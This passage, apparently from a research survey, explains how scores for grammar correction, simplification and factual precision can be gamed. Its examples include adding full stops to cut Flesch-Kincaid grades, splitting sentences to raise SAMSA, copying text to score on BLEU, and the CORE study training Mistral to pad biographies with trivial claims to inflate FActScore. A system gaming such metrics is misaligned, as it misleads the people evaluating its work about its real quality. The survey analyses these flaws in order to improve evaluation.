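One learner wrote, "This is especially to people who are overseas." The two human annotators supplied a missing word, one writing "true for people" and the other "relevant to people". None of the 15 systems compared added such a word. Three changed "to" to "for", one wrote "peoples", one added "the", and the rest left the sentence unchanged. A system that wrote "important to people" would have made a good correction but matched neither reference.

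Systems show the same tendency to change little across the whole test set. In one annotator's corrections, 36 sentences had six changed words, while no system had more than five such sentences. Systems came closest to the human rate of correction on spelling, plural endings and articles, which usually have one right answer. They fell furthest below that rate where a writer has to choose a different noun, verb or preposition.

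This pattern doesn't prove that scoring caused the caution, since choosing a new verb is also harder than adding an "s". Choshen and Abend tested the cause more directly. For each sentence, they took one system's 100 best candidates and selected the one with the highest F-score, using between one and ten references. With more references, the selected outputs changed more words. They simulated tuning without retraining the system, but the candidates stayed the same, so the test isolates the effect of coverage.

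### BLEU and simplification

Sentences have even more valid simplifications, about 2,600 each on average by Choshen and Abend's estimate. They repeated the selection experiment with a variant of SARI, a simplification score that researchers have also used as a training reward. The selected outputs again made more changes as references were added. One simplifier's selected output left 50 sentences unchanged with one reference and 29 with eight.

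More references don't always help, though. With BLEU, they can make copying look better. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, compared unchanged sentences with versions that human annotators had carefully split into shorter ones:

| Output | BLEU, one reference | BLEU, eight references | Human rating for grammar (1–5) | Human rating for meaning (1–5) |
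|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59.85 | 94.63 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| Split by people | 43.90 | 73.03 | 4.43 | 4.70 |

The single reference came from the Simple English Wikipedia, and crowd workers wrote the other eight. BLEU counts a run of words as matched if any reference contains it. The crowd workers mostly replaced difficult words, without splitting sentences or deleting content, and different workers replaced different words. Together, their eight versions contain nearly every run of words in the source, so an unchanged copy scores almost 95 out of 100.

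Sulem and colleagues also compared BLEU with human ratings of simplicity. Across seven sets of outputs without sentence splits, one of them the unchanged source, the rank correlation was −0.81 with one reference and −0.59 with eight, so simpler outputs tended to get lower BLEU scores. Seven sets is a small sample, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance. But BLEU also correlated at more than 0.8 with closeness to the source, which suggests that it mostly measured how little a system had changed the text.

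References that contain splits don't solve the problem. When Sulem and colleagues used the human splits as references and scored six systems designed to split sentences, BLEU's correlation with simplicity was −0.70. For individual sentences, it was weakly positive (0.17). Counting how few characters a system had changed correlated slightly better (0.21) and needed no references.

### Since 2018: models that change too much

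The systems that Choshen and Abend studied changed too little. Large language models, by contrast, tend to fix the errors in a sentence and then polish the rest, replacing words that were already correct, even when they are only asked to correct it.

In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When simply asked to fix grammar and spelling, all seven had high recall and poor precision. They then gave the models stricter instructions, with a list of permitted error types and eight examples, and put several sentences in each request. On the BEA-2019 test set, these changes raised Gemini's precision by 21 points and its F0.5 by 16, to 72.9. Tuning the instructions further raised its F0.5 to 78.3, almost level with the best model trained specifically for the task.

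The number of sentences per request turned out to matter by itself. These are Gemini's results on the development set with the same instructions throughout:

| Sentences per request | Left unchanged | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Scribendi, average per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.8% | 59.0 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 0.544 |
| 15 | 42.6% | 63.0 | 45.2 | 58.4 | 0.434 |
| 120 | 50.5% | 64.9 | 37.8 | 56.8 | 0.347 |

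As Gemini edited less, its precision rose and its Scribendi score fell. In the top row, Gemini changed about 66% of the sentences and averaged 0.544, which implies that roughly nine in ten of the changed sentences earned +1. At those odds, Scribendi's rule rewards editing almost everything. But only 59% of the individual edits matched the reference, and the others count as errors under F0.5. A competent model therefore has reason to edit freely under the reference-free score and to hold back under the reference-based one.

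F0.5 rewards caution only up to a point. When Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, received 120 sentences at a time, it left 81% of them unchanged, and its F0.5 fell from a peak of 50.7 to 33.6.

Another way to restrain a model is to take a vote across several of its corrections. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that recurred often enough. On web text with few errors, an edit had to appear in all eight versions. The precision of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 19.8 to 37.9, its recall fell from 61.5 to 33.1, and its F0.5 rose from 22.9 to 36.9.

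They expected voting to work because a missing article has only one or two possible corrections, so the same correction recurs, while stylistic rewrites differ each time. Choshen and Abend had found that older systems also concentrated on errors with few possible corrections, so voting in effect selects the edits that a small set of references is most likely to contain. On JFLEG, a test whose references also improve fluency, voting lowered F0.5 for two of the three general-purpose models.

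Some developers now build a preference for leaving text unchanged into the training reward. *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) gives a model 6 points for leaving an error-free sentence alone, 2.1 for a right correction and 0.1 for a wrong attempt at correcting a faulty sentence. The developers also tried 4 points for the error-free case, but kept 6 because it produced a higher F0.5. If every other outcome gets 0 points, even a model that could fix any error perfectly would get a higher average reward by leaving a sentence alone whenever the chance that it is error-free exceeds 26%. *CSRP* (2026), a method for correcting Chinese, gives +2 for leaving a correct sentence unchanged and −2 for any edit to it.

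This restraint is useful for a learner who wants to see their own mistakes. But some of the edits that count as over-correction are improvements that the reference writers didn't make. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared scores with human judgments of 12 correction systems, then added two sets of fluent rewrites by people. For ERRANT, the program researchers commonly use to compute F0.5, the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.39 to −0.58. Two unusual entries can change a correlation over 14 entries a lot, and ERRANT's rank correlation fell less, from 0.36 to −0.13. The correlations for SOME and IMPARA stayed at about 0.9, and Scribendi's fell only from 0.83 to 0.72.

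So the scores that are easiest to cheat are also the fairest to an honest rewrite. Ryu and colleagues propose their own reference-free score, SURE, which reached a correlation of 0.98 with the rewrites included. Its training also included predicting whether an output had resolved each marked error in the source. That should lower the score for changing "You" to "What", which leaves "interesting" uncorrected, but we can't confirm this from agreement with human judges on honest outputs. SOME also had a correlation above 0.9.

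## Why do simplicity measures pay for splitting sentences?

A simplifier has to change a hard sentence, so a measure of simplicity has to reward some sign that the text has become easier to read, not just copying. Many measures use the number or length of the sentences, so a system can improve its score by adding full stops.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade and SAMSA both reward splitting, though they have little else in common. Flesch-Kincaid is an old formula that counts words, sentences and syllables. SAMSA analyses the events the source describes, and its designers wanted it to reward only correct splits. Both give the mechanical split of the committee's sentence a much better score than the original.

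### A readability formula

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the school grade at which a reader could understand a text, so a lower grade means an easier text:

> grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The committee's sentence has 24 words and 35 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 24 + 11.8 × 35/24 − 15.59 = 10.98. The mechanical split only adds two full stops and leaves a fragment, but it lowers the grade to 4.74.

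Breaking N words into k sentences lowers the grade by

> 0.39 × N × (1 − 1/k)

For this sentence, the first added full stop lowers the grade by 4.68, the second by 1.56 and the third by 0.78. Their positions don't matter, because the average length depends only on the number of sentences. A full stop after every word would lower the grade to 2.01.

These are the grades for the various versions of the sentence:

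| Output | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 | 1.46 | 10.98 |
| "rejected" becomes "approved" | 24 | 1.42 | 10.49 |
| "proposal" becomes "plan" | 24 | 1.38 | 10.00 |
| Mechanical split | 8 | 1.46 | 4.74 |
| "The committee rejected the proposal." | 5 | 2.20 | 12.32 |
| Careful rewrite | 11.5 | 1.22 | 3.26 |

The careful rewrite has the best grade because its words are shorter, so the formula does reward rewording to some extent. But the mechanical split gets about four fifths of that improvement without any rewording, and three more full stops would put it ahead. The cut version gets a worse grade than the source because of its long words.

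The formula's history helps explain the problem. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, trace it to 1943, when Rudolf Flesch derived an early version from a reading test for children in grades 3 to 7. The present weights date from 1975 and come from a study of 531 US Navy personnel, who read 18 passages from training manuals. People wrote these passages and presumably put the full stops where the sentences ended. Short sentences may well go with easier material in ordinary writing, but the data did not show what happens when sentences are shortened with punctuation alone.

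Tanprasert and Kauchak tested this on the outputs of five simplification systems for news articles. They made six trivial changes to the outputs, repeated each experiment 100 times because the changes were partly random, and averaged the results. For Dress-Ls, a neural system trained with reinforcement learning, changing every sentence had these effects:

| Change to every sentence | Grade | BLEU | SARI |
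|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Insert "the" at a random point | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace a random word with "the" | 4.70 | 0.199 | 0.361 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Replace a random word with a full stop | 1.44 | 0.198 | 0.360 |
| Insert a full stop at a random point | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Insert a full stop and replace the longest word with "the" | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

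BLEU and SARI here compare the output with human references, on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting a full stop at random lowers BLEU mainly by reducing matches among longer runs of words. The share of single words that matched fell only from 0.459 to 0.430, while that of four-word runs fell from 0.138 to 0.100. SARI is based on which words a system added, kept and deleted, and inserting a full stop barely changes these.

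Tanprasert and Kauchak describe the effect on BLEU as minor. That seems a little generous, because a fall to 0.195 would put Dress-Ls behind EncDecA, a simpler neural system that scored 0.212. Someone who reported BLEU next to the grade might notice the drop. But a developer doesn't have to change every sentence. With a full stop added to just 10% of them, Dress-Ls improved its grade to 4.54 and overtook Hybrid, which had led with 4.78. Its BLEU was still 0.233, so it ranked first on all three measures.

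A system that tends to split sentences gets the same benefit even if nobody intended it. Hybrid got its good grade by deleting words, without splitting any sentences. Its output averaged 12.4 words per sentence, compared with 23.1 in the source. The deletions probably explain its BLEU of only 0.108. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend that researchers report sentence length, syllables per word and the proportion of split sentences separately, so that readers can tell these cases apart.

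### SAMSA: one event per sentence

Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *Semantic Structural Evaluation for Text Simplification*, designed SAMSA to measure whether sentences are split well. They assume that each sentence of a well-simplified text should describe one event from the source. "John got home and gave Mary a call" should become "John got home. John gave Mary a call." The split "John got home and gave. Mary called." should score badly because it separates the events from the people involved in them.

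Like USIM, SAMSA uses the UCCA scheme to find the events, or Scenes, in the source. The calculation goes as follows:

1. An annotator or a parser finds the Scenes in the source. Call their number n_inp.
2. A program pairs the source's words with words in the output. Synonyms can match, such as "commence" and "start".
3. Another program counts the sentences in the output, n_out. If there are more sentences than Scenes, the score is zero, because at least one event must be spread over several sentences.
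4. Otherwise, each Scene goes with the output sentence that contains the most of its words. If there are as many sentences as Scenes, no two Scenes can share a sentence.
5. Each Scene earns half a point if its sentence contains the key word of the action or state, usually a verb. The key words of the participants share the other half point. For "the previous president of the commission", for example, the key word is "president". Call the average over all Scenes p.
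6. The final score multiplies p by the number of sentences per Scene:

> SAMSA = (n_out / n_inp) × p

The factor n_out/n_inp lowers the score of a system that leaves several events in one sentence. Sulem and colleagues also tested an ablated version of SAMSA that omits only this factor.

### When does splitting pay?

Suppose that the source is a single sentence with n Scenes, and that the parser and the word-pairing program make no mistakes. If a system returns the sentence unchanged, all the key words survive and p is 1. There is one sentence for n Scenes, so the score is 1/n. If the system instead produces n sentences, the factor is 1 and the score is p. Splitting therefore pays whenever

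> p > 1/n

When a sentence has two Scenes, a split outscores the unchanged sentence if it keeps more than half of the key-word credit. For example, "Anna painted the fence and Tom fixed the gate." scores 0.5 if left unchanged. The correct split, "Anna painted the fence. Tom fixed the gate.", scores 1. If the system drops a verb, "Anna painted the fence. Tom the gate." still scores 0.75. Even "Anna the fence. Tom the gate." scores 0.5, the same as the original sentence.

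An unchanged sentence with four Scenes scores 0.25. A full split that lost all four verbs but kept every participant would score 0.5.

A partial split also raises the score. Dividing n Scenes among k sentences gives a score of k/n × p, so each new sentence raises the score unless it lowers p enough to cancel the gain. Going from three sentences to four in a four-Scene text raises the score from 0.75 to 0.875, even if one Scene loses its only participant. A fifth sentence reduces the score to zero because there are then more sentences than Scenes. Flesch-Kincaid, by contrast, keeps rewarding added full stops until there is one after every word.

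The committee's sentence has about four Scenes: the rejecting, the costs being high, the asking and the writing. On that assumption, its versions score as follows:

| Output | Sentences | p | SAMSA | SAMSA without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mechanical split | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Careful rewrite | 2 | at most 1 | at most 0.50 | at most 1 |
| "The committee rejected the proposal." | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

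Splitting the sentence with two full stops triples its SAMSA score. The resulting fragment doesn't lower the score, because SAMSA doesn't analyse the grammar of the output. Sulem and colleagues chose to analyse only the source, partly because system outputs can be too garbled to parse. The careful rewrite has only two sentences, so it can't outscore the mechanical split however well it preserves the meaning. SAMSA does at least heavily penalise cutting content.

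Without the factor, copying the sentence unchanged is the safest way to a high score, because the copy gets the maximum of 1 and a split can at best tie with it. Including the factor makes splitting the safest way instead.

For a source with one Scene, copying it gets the highest score under both versions. Alva-Manchego and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a couple welcomed a child on a certain date. A system returned it unchanged and got a perfect SAMSA score of 1.00. Human judges gave the output 0 for structural simplicity, on a scale where 0 means no change. The sentence may not have needed simplifying, so it isn't clear which score is right.

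### Copies and splits in practice

Measured scores follow the same pattern. Niklaus, Cetto and colleagues (2019), in *Transforming Complex Sentences into a Semantic Hierarchy*, compared unchanged sentences with the output of their own system, DisSim. It applies 35 hand-written rules repeatedly, breaking sentences into very short ones until no rule fits.

| Test set | Words per source sentence | Copy, SAMSA | DisSim, SAMSA | Copy, no factor | DisSim, no factor |
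|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLarge | 22 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Newsela | 23 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| WikiSplit | 32 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

DisSim scores higher than the copy on every test set when the factor is included, and lower on every one when it is removed. The copy's SAMSA score is lowest on WikiSplit, where the sentences are longest. This is expected from the formula, because a longer sentence usually contains more Scenes, which makes 1/n smaller. Without the factor, the copy scores slightly below 1 on every test set, probably because of parsing errors.

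The switch is even clearer in a later collection of split sentences. For *MINWIKISPLIT*, Niklaus, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) ran DisSim on a million sentences from Wikipedia and kept the cleanest results. In a sample of 1,000, the split texts averaged nearly four sentences each. They scored 0.40 on SAMSA, and the originals scored 0.36. Without the factor, the split texts scored 0.48 and the originals 0.94.

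This doesn't mean that half the meaning was lost, since two human raters gave the collection an average of 4.10 out of 5 for meaning preservation. The ablated version still gives zero to any output with more sentences than Scenes, and some of these texts probably had more.

On the Newsela news articles, simplifications by human editors scored only 0.25 on SAMSA, about half the score of the unchanged source sentences. The test set has almost exactly one simplified sentence per source sentence, so the editors' versions get no credit for splitting. The low score also reflects missing content, since the editors' sentences have 13 words instead of 23 and raters gave them just 2.94 out of 5 for meaning.

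DisSim had the best SAMSA scores in the comparison, but its designers built it to help software extract facts from text, not to produce text for people. They describe its very short sentences as "rather inapt for a human audience" and thought they might make reading harder. For example, DisSim split one sentence, about a house that was the home of Josiah Henson, who escaped from slavery to Canada in 1830, into six sentences, including "This was in 1830."

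The splits also contained errors. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023), a longer study of DisSim, reports a manual check of the rules in which about 81% of the transformations were correct. The most common mistakes were leaving out part of the source and attaching a clause to the wrong noun. A splitter can make quite a few mistakes like these and still score well under SAMSA. The study also notes that SARI favours systems that only split sentences over systems that replace words as well, so the advantage isn't limited to SAMSA.

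Human raters don't always find split sentences simpler, though whether splitting helps readers is a separate question. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *Simple and Effective Text Simplification Using Semantic and Neural Methods*, built a splitter on the same principle of one Scene per sentence. It split 208 of 359 test sentences. On a scale from −2 to +2, its output averaged only 0.16 for structural simplicity. When an expert marked the Scenes instead of the parser, the average was −0.16, slightly worse than leaving the text alone. The expert had found more Scenes, so there was more to split. The splitter's output was also much less grammatical than the source, which may have lowered both averages.

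### Do these measures agree with people?

In the original SAMSA study, five annotators judged the output of six simplification systems for 100 Wikipedia sentences. They rated grammar, meaning and structural simplicity. For structural simplicity, they had to say whether the output was simpler if they ignored the difficulty of the words. Sulem and colleagues then compared the ranking of the six systems by each measure with the ranking by people. Some of the rank correlations were:

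| Measure | Meaning | Structural simplicity | Average of all three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences split | −0.49 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| SAMSA with a parser | −0.37 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| SAMSA with hand-marked Scenes | −0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| SAMSA without the factor | 0.54 | −0.71 | 0.09 |

The best predictor of structural simplicity was the number of sentences that a system had split, regardless of whether the splits made sense. But SAMSA's more careful analysis clearly beat this simple count at predicting the average rating. Without the factor, SAMSA tracked meaning fairly well and correlated negatively with simplicity, as expected of a measure on which an unchanged copy can't lose points.

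Human ratings of simplicity and meaning were also negatively correlated (−0.77). Systems that people rated as structurally simpler tended to have removed information. It is therefore hard for a single number to track both, which is why Sulem and colleagues also used an average of the human ratings.

These numbers are fragile because they come from just six systems. If two neighbouring systems swapped places in a ranking, a correlation could fall from 0.83 to 0.71. Of the 36 correlations in the full comparison, only three had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. The annotators also disagreed about structural simplicity. Their rankings had an average pairwise correlation of just 0.14, compared with 0.92 for grammar.

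In a 2021 evaluation, Alva-Manchego and colleagues used far more data and compared individual outputs instead of whole systems. They reported absolute correlations. SAMSA's correlation was 0.058 with ratings of overall simplicity (600 outputs), 0.013 with a count of successful rewordings (372 outputs), and 0.284 with structural simplicity (1,750 outputs), which it should measure best. The Flesch-Kincaid grade had correlations of 0.117, 0.147 and 0.228, respectively. With correlations this low, neither measure is much use for judging a single simplification.

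Flaws in SAMSA only partly explain its poor result on structural simplicity. Only 17% of those 1,750 outputs contained a split, and the judges seem to have rewarded something other than splitting. One long sentence described Jeddah as the gateway to Mecca, which Muslims must visit once in their lives if they are able. One system cut everything after "Mecca". The judges gave this output the top rating of 2.00 for structural simplicity, but its SAMSA score was 0.14. Another output split a sentence correctly and kept all its content. Its SAMSA score was 1.00, but the judges rated it only 0.33.

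Alva-Manchego and colleagues suspect that the judges misunderstood their instructions. They may have, but a five-word sentence is structurally simpler than a twenty-word one. If people rate only simplicity, a system can outrank others by writing less, even when no automatic score is used.

### Easy claims and factual precision

Scores for factual accuracy have a similar problem because they also divide a text into pieces and count them. FActScore, for example, uses a language model to break an output into short claims, then checks each one against Wikipedia. The score, called factual precision, is the proportion of claims that Wikipedia supports.

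Suppose a system writes a biography with 20 claims, 11 of which are true, so its precision is 55%. The system could raise this by correcting the nine mistakes, or by adding 20 claims that are true of almost anybody, such as that the person exists or is a human being. With the added claims, 31 of the 40 are true and the precision is 77.5%, although all nine mistakes are still there. Precision counts an obvious claim as much as an informative one, just as the Flesch-Kincaid formula counts a fragment as a sentence.

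Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to exploit this. They wrote a few sample biographies full of obvious statements and a few that repeated easy facts, had the language model Mistral 7B generate many more, and trained on the results. Mistral's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, while the obvious ones scored 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%.

Even GPT-2 scored 82.2% when it wrote only obvious statements, well above the much more capable Mistral writing normally. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before repeating it can raise its score.

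They also showed that padding can hide errors. They took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims, and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

Obvious statements and repetition raise scores less when ordinary answers already score well. On medical questions, Mistral's normal answers got 83.4% on a score that checks claims by searching the web. Obvious statements raised this to just 83.6%, and repetition raised it to 87.3%.

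Jiang and colleagues propose a filter called CORE as a remedy. It weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only generalities, such as that the subject is a person. It then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. Repeated claims drop out because they imply each other, and obvious ones because they have almost no weight. With the filter, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, its obvious ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%. The filter lowered the score of GPT-2's obvious biographies from 82.2% to 0.68%.

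Even with the filter, a biography with only one claim would still score 100% precision if that claim were informative and true, unless the evaluator also penalises short outputs or checks for missing information.

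## Why do some measures pay for canonical word order?

A system can also raise some scores by reordering the words of a sentence, without splitting it or changing any of the words. Most languages have a default word order, which linguists call canonical. In English it is subject, verb, object, as in "The committee rejected this proposal." A writer can also put the object first, as in "This proposal the committee rejected," which is much rarer but is grammatical and means nearly the same thing.

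The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives both versions the same grade because it ignores word order. Other measures distinguish them by using the distance between related words, the probabilities a language model assigns, or parsing software that is more accurate on ordinary sentences.

### Dependency distance and tree depth

A dependency analysis links every word except the main verb to the word it depends on. For example, an article depends on its noun, and a subject or object depends on its verb. The distance of a link is the number of positions from one word to the other, and the mean dependency distance is the average over all links.

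| Word | Depends on | Distance, canonical order | Distance, object first |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | committee | 1 | 1 |
| committee | rejected | 1 | 1 |
| this | proposal | 1 | 1 |
| proposal | rejected | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 5/4 = 1.25 | 6/4 = 1.5 |

Only the link between "proposal" and "rejected" changes, because the subject now comes between them. The measure is based on the idea that a longer link makes a reader hold a word in memory for longer.

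Canonical order doesn't always win, though. In a simple sentence like this one, suppose that the subject has s words, the object has o words, and the object's main noun comes last. Moving the object to the front changes the total distance by

> s + 1 − o

For "this proposal", that is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. For "this long and expensive proposal", it is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2, so the measure favours putting the object first. With a one-word subject such as "it", moving "this proposal" makes no difference. Dependency distance therefore rewards canonical order only when the object is short enough relative to the subject.

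Mean dependency distance rewards splitting more consistently. In "Anna painted the fence and Tom fixed the gate", one common annotation scheme links "fixed" to "painted", five words away, and the mean distance is about 1.9. Splitting the sentence in two and dropping "and" removes that link and lowers the mean to about 1.3.

Tree depth is the number of links between the main verb and the word furthest down the chain. It is 2 for both versions of the committee's sentence, since "this" depends on "proposal" and "proposal" on "rejected". Reordering a sentence keeps the same links, so its depth doesn't change if the analysis is correct. Splitting can reduce depth, as it does for Anna and Tom's sentence, from 3 to 2. *Creating a silver standard for patent simplification* (2023) reports that simplified patent sentences had clearly shallower trees, but they were also much shorter than the originals.

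A related measure, the number of words before the main verb, does penalise fronting directly. *Translate or Simplify First* (Dahan, Toledano and colleagues, 2026) used it, along with tree depth and the proportion of passives, to compare simplifications by language models. The committee's sentence has two words before its main verb in canonical order and four with the object first.

### Does simplification shorten the distances?

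*Role of Dependency Distance in Text Simplification* (Lee, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether mean dependency distance falls when somebody simplifies only the grammar. The study used 220 sentences from 11 groups, ordered by how common their grammatical structure is in the English Wikipedia. A medical librarian simplified the structure of each sentence, and ChatGPT-3.5 did the same with instructions to keep the words and change only the syntax.

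| Version | Mean dependency distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.90 | 0.63 |
| Simplified by the librarian | 2.77 | 0.60 |
| Simplified by ChatGPT-3.5 | 2.87 | 0.62 |

The librarian's versions were about 4% lower than the originals, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and ChatGPT's were 1% lower. The differences between the three sets were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the test treated all 660 sentences as unrelated when they were three versions of the same 220. A paired comparison might have found a reliable difference for the librarian.

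The original sentences had about the same mean dependency distance in all 11 groups, even though the groups were supposed to run from easy to hard grammar. This is a more serious problem for the measure, because it didn't track the difficulty it was meant to capture.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is based on the probability that a language model gives each word after seeing the words before it. For a text of m words, it is

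> perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × the sum of log P(word | previous words))

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a change halves the probability of one word in a five-word sentence and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, perplexity rises by about 15%.

Reordering changes what comes before each word, so the same words can have quite different perplexities. A model learns its probabilities from existing text, and *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes fronted objects as extremely uncommon in natural language. Extra examples don't necessarily help. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) trained an older type of network on 864 additional examples of fronting, and it still didn't learn how the construction works.

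Larger models have a more flexible sense of order. Tur, Kamath and Reddy (2025), in *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences*, compared the probabilities that models such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and OLMo gave to pairs of English sentences. They looked at phrases that can change places after the verb, as in these two versions:

- "I met the tall man selling water to marathon runners at the park."
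- "I met at the park the tall man selling water to marathon runners."

The first has the default order, with the object straight after the verb. It would sound better than the second if the object were just "the man", but many people prefer the second when the object is this long. The models' preference for the default order also weakened as the object grew longer. On average, a slight preference for it remained for this construction, but for two others the models came to prefer the shifted order. The second sentence already scores better on dependency distance, at 1.75 against 2.17 if prepositions depend on the verb, so the two measures can disagree.

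Tur and colleagues also asked 126 native speakers which version sounded more natural in 500 pairs. The models' preferences correlated with the speakers' at between 0.13 and 0.65, depending on the model and the construction. A score based on perplexity would therefore reward some reorderings that people like and some they don't.

Scribendi is especially open to this, since a system can move a phrase back to its usual place without failing the similarity check.

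Perplexity has other weaknesses as a measure of fluency. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to score 2,786 texts from well-reviewed Wikipedia articles. Repeating the last ten tokens of each text 12 times lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8, though it made the texts much worse. In a related test, removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. A few extreme values probably inflate these averages, but repeating the tokens 12 times lowered perplexity for every text.

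They also found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity. Two consecutive sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 when scored separately, but 61 when scored together. Scoring each sentence separately may therefore penalise splitting while discarding the context that could make an unusual word order predictable.

### Parser errors

Evaluators usually analyze sentences with a parser. If the parser makes more mistakes on unusual word orders, a score can change with the word order even when the property it measures doesn't.

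"This proposal the committee rejected" shows how this could happen. A parser could mistake it for a noun phrase meaning "this proposal, which the committee rejected". "Proposal" would then be the main word, with "rejected" depending on it, and the tree depth would rise from 2 to 3. Restoring the canonical order would bring the depth back down by preventing the error, not by simplifying the structure. The mean dependency distance would stay at 1.5, because the link between "proposal" and "rejected" would change only in direction.

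USIM, which compares the meaning graphs of a source and a correction, seems to give higher scores to standard word order because of its parser. Choshen and Abend applied human corrections to learners' sentences one at a time and recorded how each type changed the score. The corrections were supposed to preserve the meaning, so the average change should have been close to zero, but corrections to word order raised the score a lot. USIM's meaning graphs don't depend on word order, so Choshen and Abend thought the parser was probably responsible. Replacing malformed words and adding missing verbs had similar effects.

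This doesn't contradict the perfect score that USIM gives an unchanged sentence. The "source" in this experiment was a randomly chosen stage in the series of corrections, so many edits applied to sentences that already differed from it. The corrections also fixed incorrect word order. The results show that a parser can create a reward for reordering, but not that USIM penalises a correct sentence that puts its object first.

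SAMSA avoids this problem for outputs, because it parses only the source. Matching words count equally wherever they appear in an output sentence.

### What reordering can lose

Writers often have a reason to depart from the default order. Compare two ways of continuing after "The mayor sent two proposals":

- "The first the committee accepted. The second it rejected."
- "The committee accepted the first. It rejected the second."

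Both versions report the same decisions, but the first makes the contrast between the two proposals more prominent by putting them in matching positions. Similarly, "This proposal the committee rejected" emphasises the proposal and hints that the committee treated others differently. In speech, stress can give the canonical version the same emphasis, but ordinary writing doesn't show stress.

Word order also connects a sentence to the one before it. Fujihara, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Topicalization in Language Models*, explain that information related to the preceding text usually comes first. In their example, "I broke a vase yesterday" is followed more naturally by "The vase was in the room" than by "There was a vase in the room", which seems to introduce another vase. Both continuations are fine on their own, so a score computed one sentence at a time provides no basis for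 choosing between them.

English often uses the passive to link a sentence to the one before it. *Does Dependency Locality Predict Non-canonical Word Order in Hindi?* (Ranjan and van Schijndel, 2024) discusses a Hindi news report that says two airlines have been notified. The next sentence begins with its object, "this notice". The paper's English translation keeps the notice at the front by using a passive, "This notice has been issued by", followed by the official's title. A simplifier that made the sentence active to lower its proportion of passives would put the official first and weaken the link.

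### Languages with freer word order

In English, word order shows who did what to whom, which limits how much a system can safely rearrange. Japanese marks these roles with particles after the nouns, so the three nouns in "a teacher gave a student a book" can appear in various orders, as long as the verb comes last. According to *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), word order in Finnish and Turkish mainly conveys a sentence's topic or emphasis. A system could therefore restore the canonical order in these languages without changing who did what, and a check on the basic facts would miss the change in topic or emphasis.

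Perplexity could encourage canonical word order. Kuribayashi, Ito and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models as an Alternative Evaluator of Word Order Hypotheses*, showed Japanese speakers pairs of sentences that differed only in order and told them not to imagine a context. On 2,600 pairs where at least nine out of ten people agreed, the choices of two language models correlated with the human choices at 0.89 and 0.90. These were the clearest cases, and the models had trained on sentences in shuffled order, so they couldn't learn how one sentence leads to the next. The result is good evidence that perplexity identifies the default order, but a writer may have had a good reason to use a different one.

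In languages that put the verb last, both the subject and the object come before the verb, and the total dependency distance is lower when the longer phrase comes first. Moving the object to the front changes the total by s − o, which is a reduction whenever the object is longer than the subject. In the sentence about the notice, the object has two words and the subject has six, so the journalist's order adds four positions. That example isn't typical of Hindi news text, where direct objects at the front are usually longer than the subjects. Ranjan and van Schijndel found that putting these objects first tended to shorten the distances.

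They also tested whether various measures could pick out a journalist's original sentence from versions in other orders. When the original began with its direct object and the alternative was canonical, the results were:

| Measure | Original correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Dependency length | 68% |
| Predictability of the grammatical structure | 59% |
| Predictability from the two previous words | 79% |
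| Predictability from a neural model updated on the previous sentence | 80% |

A language model doesn't always favour canonical order, even though 88% of the original sentences used it. Where journalists had put the object first, that order was usually the more predictable one. The measure based on grammatical structure did worse, and Ranjan and van Schijndel attribute this to its bias towards common structures.

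People had a similar bias. When 44 native speakers saw the preceding sentence and chose between two continuations, they preferred the journalist's version in 86% of all pairs, but in only 11 of the 20 pairs where that version began with a direct object. Twenty pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but if the preference is real, a score trained on human ratings could favour canonical order even when the raters see the context.

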